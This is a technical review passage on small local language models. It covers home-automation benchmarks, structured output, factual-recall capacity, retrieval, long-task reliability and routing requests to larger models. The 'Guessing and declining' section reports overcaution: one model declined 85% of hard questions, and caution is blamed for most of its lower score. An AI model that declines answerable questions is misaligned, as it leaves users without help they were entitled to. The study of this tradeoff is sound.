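- write the Python code that an automation needs

They used 280 cases from a real household and a real office to test seven local models at 4 bits and two models that Anthropic hosts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right.

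| Model | Sort requests | Classify home questions | Control devices | Plan | Write code | All 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50 | 71 | 34 | 8 | 24 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83 | 89 | 56 | 46 | 34 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
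| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

Larger models weren't always better. Qwen3.5 4B did worse than Qwen3.5 2B at controlling devices, because it returned an empty list for 73% of the commands it should have carried out. Gemma 4 26B A4B did slightly worse than the 12B model at writing code.

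Kasnesis and colleagues then compared Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best local model overall, with each hosted model case by case. The only statistically significant differences were in code writing, where both hosted models did better. The local model matched them on ordinary Python but did worse on functions specific to Wactorz, although the prompt explained the rules for these functions with correct and incorrect examples. The lack of a significant difference at the other four jobs is only limited evidence that the models perform equally well, because each job had just 28 to 116 cases. In device control, Sonnet 5 succeeded in five cases where the local model failed, and the reverse never happened.

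Most of the local models that performed about as well as the hosted ones are too large to count as small, and they ran on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. Wactorz gets 92% of the cases right with the larger local models, but it would get 79% with the best model under 10 billion parameters for each job, no better than Gemma 4 E4B alone. The drop is largest in planning, where no model that size got more than 52% of the plans right. The prompt for controlling devices would also be a problem on a phone because it lists every device in the building and averages 28,000 tokens, for which Qwen3-8B would need about 4 GB of key-value cache.

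Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often a model operates the wrong device, a safety problem that matters more than a few points of accuracy in a house with a smart lock. In 39 of the device-control cases, the user asked for a device that the building didn't have, and the model should have done nothing. Gemma 4 E2B operated some other device in 87% of these cases and Qwen3.5 2B in 67%. Qwen3.5 0.8B never made this mistake, but only because it returned an empty list for every command, including the ones it should have carried out. Allowing a model to name only devices that exist would not solve the problem, because 53 of the 70 wrong instructions already named a real device.

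Kasnesis and colleagues also sent 46 requests through the running system, and one person judged the results. With Sonnet 5 doing everything, 40 requests succeeded. When Sonnet 5 only planned and wrote code and local models did the rest, 39 succeeded, at 28% of the cost. With local models doing everything, 36 succeeded. The judge knew which setup was running and the test covered one building, so a gap of one request means little. Still, the live result is consistent with the offline finding that local models can sort requests and control devices while a hosted model plans and writes code.

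### Getting structured output from a very small model

Software that calls a model usually needs the reply in a fixed format, often JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. William Oliveira, the developer who wrote *Less Is More*, found this surprisingly hard to get from the models in Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android. He used Gemma 4 E2B on phones with plenty of memory and Qwen3 0.6B on the rest. At first he asked the model for a whole puzzle in JSON, with the secret word, its category, difficulty and rarity, and five hints.

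In early tests, 30% to 50% of the words had the wrong number of letters. Models read text as tokens, which makes it hard for them to count letters. Oliveira added warnings in capitals and an example of a word that would be rejected, which cut the error rate to 10% to 15%. Most early replies also wrapped the JSON in formatting marks that broke the game's code for reading replies. Qwen3 0.6B often translated the field names into Portuguese, and some hints contained the secret word. The hints became repetitive after about three to five puzzles in one session.

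A model is more likely to make at least one such error when asked for several fields at once. If it gets each field right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* fields right with probability *q*ⁿ. In Oliveira's illustration, *q* is 0.85, so the model would get every field right 32% of the time with seven fields and 72% of the time with two.

Oliveira wrote a parser that tries five methods in turn, one of which ignores the field names and identifies each value by its type. When a puzzle failed a check, the game sent the reason back to the model and retried. It also started a new session every five puzzles. The most effective fix was to give the model less to do. The finished game takes its words from a prepared list, and the model only writes three short hints for each. If the model fails, the game shows generic hints such as the number of letters. Time per puzzle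 fell from 15–30 seconds to 1–2 seconds, and word-choice errors disappeared.

These error rates are one developer's estimates from five days of work, and Oliveira did not run a larger model for comparison. Software could prevent most of the formatting errors by restricting the model to tokens that keep the JSON valid, and Oliveira recommends that the makers of phone software build this in. The restriction would not help a model count letters correctly or write in the right language.

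### Are small models enough for most agent work?

The best-known case for using small models in agents is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia (2025). They argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes, easier to adapt and cheaper to run. They recommend that agents use small models by default and call a large one only when needed. Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, go further for personal agents, which they think should run on the user's own devices. They claim that small models are already good enough for a personal agent's typical work, such as calling other software, scheduling and writing structured summaries.

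Both arguments depend on most calls being narrow and repetitive. Wactorz supports this, since three of its five kinds of call need only a label or a short list of instructions. In the live test, it also handled several requests with ready-made automations, so no model had to write code for them. The evidence for other agents is weaker. Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the automation tool Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, and did not try replacing any calls with a small model. Even if the estimates are right, a large model would still have to handle 30% to 60% of the calls.

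The evidence is weaker for the claim that small models are already capable enough. Belcak and colleagues rely mostly on benchmark results, such as an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o at tool calling. Yet the best tool caller in the 2026 phone benchmark failed 23% of its tasks. Tian and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on tool use and information seeking. But models of that size got about half of the plans wrong when planning home automations, which is the kind of work they have in mind. Tian and colleagues accept that benchmarks may miss failures in everyday use and call reliability "the binding constraint at small scale".

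Belcak and colleagues reply that a developer can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough. They suggest recording an agent's calls, removing private data, grouping the calls into recurring tasks and training a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The relation-extraction results support this for tasks with plenty of labelled data. On the two literary datasets, more than 99% of the best fine-tuned models' answers were valid labels, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4, so fine-tuning may also prevent formatting errors like those Oliveira encountered. Kasnesis and colleagues did not fine-tune any of their models, and a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model might well learn Wactorz's special functions. However, the recorded calls would normally come from a large model, so a developer would still need one to get started.

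Another objection is that larger models understand language and the world better, which helps even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues answer that agents break problems into steps so simple that this hardly matters. But a person or a model has to break the problem down first. Oliveira did this by hand in Palabrita. In Wactorz the planning model does it, and planning is where small models fell furthest behind. This is a good reason to combine small and large models, as Belcak and colleagues recommend. It also makes Tian and colleagues' vision of a personal agent that normally runs on the device harder to achieve with current small models.

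Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, though they admit that "the jury is still out" on whether data centres' economies of scale cancel this advantage. Smaller models also saved money in the home-automation study, but not all of the savings depended on running models locally. Sonnet 5 cost $12.13 for the 280 cases, and 81% of that went on the long device-control prompts. The local models are counted as free, again excluding electricity and hardware. Using the hosted Haiku 4.5 for everything cost $3.06, a saving of 75%, and lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%.

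## Why do small models know fewer facts, and does looking things up help?

Small models are much worse at recalling facts than at reasoning. In the phone benchmark, the best model answered 79% of graduate-level science questions correctly, but Artificial Analysis found that none answered more than 15% of the factual questions correctly. A model can use one method to solve millions of different equations, but it has to store each museum's opening date separately, because knowing one doesn't help it work out another.

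In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) assembled 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding year of a small museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist, and used them to test 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. At that rate, a 1-trillion-parameter model would score about 38 points higher than a 4-billion-parameter one. Turning on a model's reasoning mode added only 2.3 points on average.

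Better training has not made up for small size in factual recall, either. Li compared open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, scores on the graduate-level science test rose by about 2 points a month, while factual recall rose by 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li admitted that an AI agent had produced the first version of the study in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran the code and found a scoring step that did not match the paper's description and faults in about 9% of the questions. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of the leading closed models from roughly 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, so the method is a poor way to estimate undisclosed parameter counts. But the finding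 that recall had not improved at a fixed model size held up in all their checks. The figures above come from Li's revised version, which fixes the scoring and drops the questions that Li's own audit found ambiguous.

### How much a parameter can store

To measure storage, researchers need to know exactly how much information the training text contains. Two teams therefore made up their own text, and both in effect calculated

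bits stored per parameter = (bits in the data − bits the trained model still can't predict) ÷ parameters

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and recording all of one person's details takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. With 100 appearances, the maximum was about 1 bit.

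In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On ordinary web text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns.

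For factual questions, 2 bits is probably the better guide, because Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that a model could use what it had stored, whereas Morris and colleagues counted any token the model could predict. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the people, then tested it on the other half.

### What a 4-billion-parameter model could hold

Multiplying these figures by 4 billion gives an upper limit on what a small model could store.

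| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total storage | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 1.8 GB | – |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 1 GB | 168 million |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 0.5 GB | 84 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.35 GB | 59 million |

The last row is closest to what a phone would run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much knowledge a model could store, but rounding them to 4 bits cut that amount by more than half.

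Even so, these totals look large. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge in 20.5 billion words. At the same rate, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words would contain about 3 billion bits, slightly more than the 2.8 billion in the last row. If storage capacity were the only limit, a phone model could know nearly everything in Wikipedia.

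Real models fall far short of this, partly because their parameters also have to store grammar, reasoning and programming. None of these studies measures what share is left for facts. Many facts also appear far fewer than 100 times in the training text, surrounded by text of no lasting use. When Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of people who almost never reappeared, the model stored one-twentieth as many useful facts as it did without those biographies. When they put a marker in front of each useful passage, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia article, it stored half as many as it did without them. Developers of small models therefore have good reason to choose and label their training text carefully.

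The calculation also leaves out reasons a model could hold more facts. Real facts are partly predictable (a capital is usually a large city), so they take up fewer bits than random ones. Simulating the rounding during training, as Google does for its Gemma models, might also preserve more than the 0.7 bits in the table. Finally, the calculation assumes that results from models of at most 500 million parameters hold at eight times that size.

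Mixture-of-experts models can store facts in experts they rarely use. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. An ordinary model of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much. Li also found that a model's total parameters predicted recall better than the number it used for each token. The idle experts are therefore worth the memory they take up for someone who wants a model to recall facts.

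### Guessing and declining

The factual test in the phone benchmark has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, specifies that models answer without search tools or reference text. Ornith-1.0-9B scored 15%. In September, the best frontier model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 67%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. A later version of the test leaves out the questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

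Artificial Analysis also uses the test to measure how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer, mostly by declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Among the four leading models for which Artificial Analysis reported this figure at launch, LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79% and Nanbeige4.2-3B 33%. The two versions of Qwen3.5 9B scored 24% with reasoning on and 1% with it off.

A model that declines can be more useful than one that knows slightly more. Suppose model A answers 15 of 100 questions correctly and 84 wrongly, while model B answers 10 correctly and 19 wrongly and declines the other 71. When A gives an answer, it is right 15% of the time, compared with 34% for B. If a wrong answer costs the user *c* times what a right one is worth, A is the better choice only when

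15 − 84*c* > 10 − 19*c*

which means that *c* is less than 1/13. That might be true in a pub quiz, but hardly for a question about medicine doses. A refusal also tells the user, or the software, to look elsewhere.

Whether a model gives a wrong answer or no answer when it fails a question seems to depend more on its training than its size. On Li's harder questions, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89–97% of the questions they failed, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 98%, but the smaller versions of GPT-5 did so for only 3–4%. On the revised Artificial Analysis test, the 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 has a rate of 8%, close to the 4% of the best frontier models.

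A low rate can also mean that a model declines too often. A model that refused every question would never give a wrong answer and would get half the marks on this part of the phone benchmark. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in one difficult group, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Sonnet 4 also scored 21.5 points lower overall. Li thinks caution explains most of that gap, although it is hard to tell from outside whether a model that declines knows the answer.

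### Letting the model look things up

In retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The facts can then be kept in a device's storage, which is far larger than its working memory. The text of English Wikipedia would take up roughly 27 GB at six bytes a word.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a typical system, a phone app chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Their software splits the policy documents into passages of about 1,500 characters. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a student asks a question, the software computes its embedding, finds the six passages with the closest embeddings and gives those passages to a 3-billion-parameter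 Llama model, which writes the answer. The Llama model runs on a server, but it is small enough for a phone.

Three people graded its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.63 for being supported by the documents and 1.24 for being correct. Farinas and colleagues also gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, the same passages and found that larger models did not reliably give better answers. That is encouraging for small models, but the answers were graded strictly on keeping to the documents, so a large model's wider knowledge had little room to help.

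The gap was clearer on harder material. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has 250 questions about laser fusion experiments. It reports scores for a Gemma 4 model and GPT-5.4, with and without two systems that search the scientific literature.

| Model | No search | First search system | Second search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
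| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Search cut the gap from 28.5 points to about 15. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing, presumably because it already knew most of what the searches found. Gemma 4 comes in sizes up to 30.7 billion parameters, so a model that fits on a phone might gain less.

The Los Alamos team also tried putting the knowledge into the weights. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model further on fusion research and then fine-tuned it, which raised its score from about 30 to 40 but made its answers worse on 53 of the 250 questions. Retrieval gave Gemma 4 a larger gain without any training. Retrieval also lets users check which document an answer came from, and new results can be added to the collection without retraining the model.

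### Where retrieval fails

Poor search results can make a small model less accurate than it is without search. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, with a random 2% of Wikipedia as the collection to search. The best search method returned a passage containing the answer in its top five results for only 16% of the questions. With that method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 17.5% of the questions correctly, down from 24.0% without search. The passages seem to have distracted the models from answers they could already give. Of the questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without passages, it got 51% wrong with them. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

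To rule out bad search, Pandey also gave each model a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, or about 21% counting partial matches and wordy answers. Pandey concludes that models this small can't make good use of what they retrieve.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Pandey chose these passages by searching for the words of the answer, and found a match for 756 of 1,000 questions. A random 2% of Wikipedia is unlikely to cover three-quarters of the questions, so many of the passages probably mention the right year or city in an unrelated context. In that case, the model's refusals, which made up 24% of its failures, were often reasonable. Pandey also tested 2024 models that weren't fine-tuned for this task. The experiment is better evidence that irrelevant passages hurt the models' answers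 than that relevant ones don't help.

One remedy is to search only when the model doesn't know the answer. In Pandey's main test, searching for every question lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall score by about 3 points. Searching only for the questions it couldn't answer alone would have raised the score by 6.5 points. This works only if a model can tell when it doesn't know, which is another reason to prefer one that declines to answer over one that always guesses.

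Long passages are a further problem. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that longer and noisier passages hurt small models more than larger ones, although small models came close on research questions when the search suited the task, especially where answers had to cite sources. Many phone apps also allow only 4,000 tokens, and six passages like those in the exam chatbot take up about 2,250 of them. In the fusion study, the second search system used 3.4 times as many tokens as the first but scored less than one point higher.

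There is less evidence on questions that combine several facts. Farinas and colleagues describe their chatbot as weak at combining policies, but its correctness score on those questions was only slightly lower than on the simplest ones (1.31 versus 1.37). Pandey included questions that need two facts, but guaranteed the model only the passage with the final answer. Retrieval also can't do a model's calculations for it. Claude Sonnet 5, the best model in the fusion study, scored only 58.9 on numerical calculations, its lowest score for any type of question. It answered without search, so the score doesn't show how much retrieval would have helped. A document could have supplied formulas, but the model would still have had to choose the right one and carry out each step correctly.

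## Why do small models fail at long tasks, and do repeated attempts help?

A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one over the whole task. If a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *p* finishes the task with probability *p*ⁿ, as with the fields of a Palabrita puzzle.

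| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

The last column is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*. Cutting a model's error rate from 5% to 1% raises its score on a test of single steps by only four points, but lets it finish tasks about five times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. The formula also implies that short tests can make small models look closer to large ones than they are. The best tool caller on the phone benchmark got 77% of its tasks right, and at that rate it would get four in a row right only 35% of the time.

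### When the steps are not independent

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. A model can notice a mistake and fix it, which raises its chances, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*ⁿ only as a baseline. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs that called web services. Based on the models' success rates on the separate jobs, they were expected to finish 41% of the 20-job chains, but they finished 74%. One reason is that a model that copes with the early jobs in a given system usually copes with the later ones too. The other is that the grading checked only the last job and the earlier jobs that later ones depended on, so the true gap is probably smaller.

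Other experiments found that steps get harder as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, and smaller models made errors sooner. When the researchers planted more errors earlier in the conversation, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, so seeing its own mistakes seems to make a model more likely to make others.

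Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, but reasoning is slow on a phone and doesn't remove every problem caused by length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models in which asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

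Inherited mistakes also reduce success in programming. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a test in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

Researchers haven't settled whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a typical task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the risk stays constant, so an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, measured in the time a human would need. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. Zhao proves that the question can't be settled from a curve of success against task length, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce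 the same curve as a falling risk.

Local models can do far worse than hosted ones on long tasks. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) compares a local model with OpenAI's hosted GPT-6.1-Sol at building circuit simulations. On three tasks, the local model succeeded in 1 of 48 runs and the hosted model in 12 of 12. The hosted model never needed more than half its budget, while the local model could use up the same budget before writing anything.

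### Thirty-two attempts at each task

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may succeed only some of the time. Suvarna and colleagues distinguished these cases using terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a system, repair code or process data. They used 100 tasks from TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of it trained further for terminal work. The frontier model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token.

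Each model made 32 attempts at every task, starting from a fresh copy of the environment each time, and the task's own tests decided whether it had succeeded. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. At *k* = 32 it is simply the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

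| Model | TBLite, pass@1 | TBLite, pass@32 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 85.0 | 21.6 | 56.2 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 84.0 | 31.5 | 61.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 62.3 | – |

On TBLite, the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 fell from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0 with 32. The extra terminal training raised Qwen3.5-9B's first-attempt score by 13 points but left the share of TBLite tasks it could solve with repeated attempts at about 85%, so the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Qwen3.5-9B's failures are concentrated in tasks that it rarely or never solves. If it had a 42% chance at every task instead, 32 attempts would solve practically all of them.

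The 17.7-point gap may be too low, because the main tests ran in agent software designed for small models. In a comparison of four agent programs, with three runs each, GLM-5.2 scored 84.2 in its best program and Tmax-9B scored 57.7 in its best, a difference of 26.5 points.

The second measurement was whether a model can pick out a correct solution. The researchers asked each model to read the logs of all 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, score each attempt between 0 and 1, and choose the one with the highest score.

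| How one of the 32 attempts was chosen | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| By Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| By Tmax-9B | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| By a perfect judge | 85.0 | 56.2 |

On TBLite, the small models captured 28% to 31% of the possible gain from repeated attempts, and GLM-5.2 captured 53%. So when Qwen3.5-9B makes 32 attempts and judges them itself, it solves 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.8% for GLM-5.2 in a single attempt. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

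Using the large model as the judge would fix much of this. When GLM-5.2 judged Tmax-9B's attempts, it captured 72% of the possible gain. That works out to about 76% of tasks solved, slightly more than GLM-5.2 solves itself in a single attempt. But it would have to read up to 1.5 million tokens per task (32 logs of up to 48,000 tokens each), so it might as well do the task itself.

For the third measurement, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, before starting. All three were too optimistic on TBLite, GLM-5.2 by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), for which lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have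 scored by answering "50%" every time.

### Eight attempts by a small model against one by a large one

Galanti and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about repetition, using short programming problems. A personal device has arithmetic to spare while it generates text, so extra attempts made in parallel take little extra time up to the break-even batch. A smaller model also starts with a lead because it has fewer weights to fetch. By their formula, it stays at least as fast as one attempt by the larger model while

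number of attempts ≤ (larger model's parameters ÷ smaller model's parameters) × break-even batch

On the ordinary computer processor discussed earlier, which breaks even at 5 tokens with a 4-bit model, a 7-billion-parameter model could in theory make about 20 attempts in the time a 32-billion-parameter model takes to make one.

The researchers tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models. The small model wrote several programs for each problem, and software ran them against some tests supplied with the benchmark and picked one that passed. Hidden tests then checked whether that program was correct. In another experiment, a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own tests.

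| Benchmark | 32 billion, 1 attempt | 7 billion, 8 attempts, supplied tests | Speed gain on an Nvidia B200 | 4-bit 7 billion, 50 attempts, supplied tests | 4-bit 7 billion, 50 attempts, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1 | 89.4 | 2.2× | 87.8 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | 77.9 | 77.8 | 2.0× | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1 | 27.5 | 5.9× | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6 | 62.7 | 1.3× | 67.9 | 53.5 |

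With eight attempts and supplied tests, the 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter model on all four benchmarks, using less than a quarter of the memory. The larger model had only one attempt, so the comparison is relevant to someone whose device can't hold that model, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Even here, the 3-billion-parameter model with eight attempts trailed on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the problems had no correct program among 500 attempts, so no method of choosing among them could help. On BigCodeBench, the score falls from 67.9 to 53.5 without the supplied tests, because many correct and incorrect programs got identical results on the tests the model wrote.

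Most of the timings come from the B200, a data-centre chip with far more spare arithmetic capacity than a laptop. The team also timed two Apple machines with 64 GB of memory, using a 14-billion-parameter model as the baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model needed two to four attempts to match it and was still 1.5 to 2.4 times faster. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower than the baseline on both machines. The team did not time phones, where heat would add a further limit.

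### When a retry is worth making

Both studies found that small models can produce many more correct solutions than their first attempts suggest, but their systems chose among the attempts differently. Galanti and colleagues could run each program against tests, and their results were weakest where the model had to write those tests itself. In the terminal study, the judges had only a written log and could not run anything. A small model that could check the finished work by running its own tests might do better than 54.2%. Suvarna and colleagues suggest this approach for future work.

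Repetition is most useful for jobs with a quick, reliable check, such as code that comes with tests, output that must fit a fixed format, or a proof that a computer can verify. It helps even more if the check comes after each step. In the 50-step task with 95% reliability per step, one full attempt succeeds 8% of the time. Making 32 full attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 92%, but takes 1,600 steps. If software could catch every error as it happened and allow one retry, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time, and the whole task would succeed 88% of the time after only about 53 steps. The 92% and 88% figures assume independent attempts and a perfect check, so real gains would be smaller.

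An agent can write 32 versions of a program and keep the best one, but it can't do that with tasks like sending an email. For such tasks, Wan and colleagues prefer to measure how often a model succeeds on all five of five attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of their 19 models, scored 26 points below its single-attempt average, while the frontier models scored only 2 to 4 points below theirs.

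Parallel attempts also use more memory when the task is long. The programs in the Galanti study were answers to prompts of a few hundred tokens, but a terminal agent's log can reach tens of thousands of tokens. Each parallel attempt needs its own key-value cache for everything after the shared prompt. With Qwen3-8B, eight attempts of 30,000 tokens each would need about 35 GB for the caches alone.

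### Passing hard requests to a larger model

A small model can pass a request to a larger one in a data centre instead of trying again. In the home-automation study, the developers decided in advance which model would handle each job. A more flexible system lets the small model answer first, estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and passes the request on if the estimate falls below a threshold.

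Saad-Falcon and colleagues' simulation of energy savings, which used only single questions, also estimated cost. Choosing the right model 80% of the time would cut the cost by 59% compared with sending every question to the large model, and choosing it 60% of the time would cut it by 44.5%. But the simulation assumes that every misrouted question goes to the large model, so answers never get worse. In practice, the dangerous mistake is a wrong answer that the small model gives with high confidence, because nothing in the system would send that question to the large model.

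Overconfidence makes such mistakes common. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on TBLite averaged about 80%, but its actual success rate was 42%, so a rule that skipped tasks with forecasts below 50% would probably have kept many that the model would fail. On one terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are not much help either in telling right answers from wrong ones, at least in very small models. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer on short questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the models gave every token a probability close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong.

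Asking the same question several times gave a better signal of when to hand it to a larger model. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose D with complete certainty, but five attempts produced D, A, B, D and C. The disagreement sent the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which correctly answered B. The method used around 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. It failed completely for Gemma 3 1B, which gave the same wrong answers every time. Mudgal used only 20 to 50 questions per test and didn't compare the method with handing over a random share of questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

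Training affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that, after distillation, reported a confidence of 1.0 although it failed nearly half the time. A revised training method lowered its average confidence to about 0.3, with 58% of its answers correct. That confidence is too low for its accuracy, but this is the safer error because the system would hand off some questions unnecessarily instead of keeping ones it gets wrong.

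Hosted models differ in the same way. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small Claude model graded school work and passed uncertain cases to a large one, matching the large model's quality at 76% lower cost. A small Gemini model had high confidence on nearly every case, so the same arrangement lost accuracy. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found, on five language datasets, that developers can improve the decision about which cases to pass on by adjusting a model's confidence against questions with known answers.

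An agent can also pass single steps to a larger model. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, built a filter that estimates whether the small model's next action will fail, using signals such as whether the tool call is valid, whether repeated proposals agree and how much harm a mistake could do. On calendar, email and file tasks that took about four steps on average, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 48% alone and a 7-billion-parameter model completed 82% alone. When the filter passed 30% of the smaller model's actions to the larger one, the two together completed 69%.

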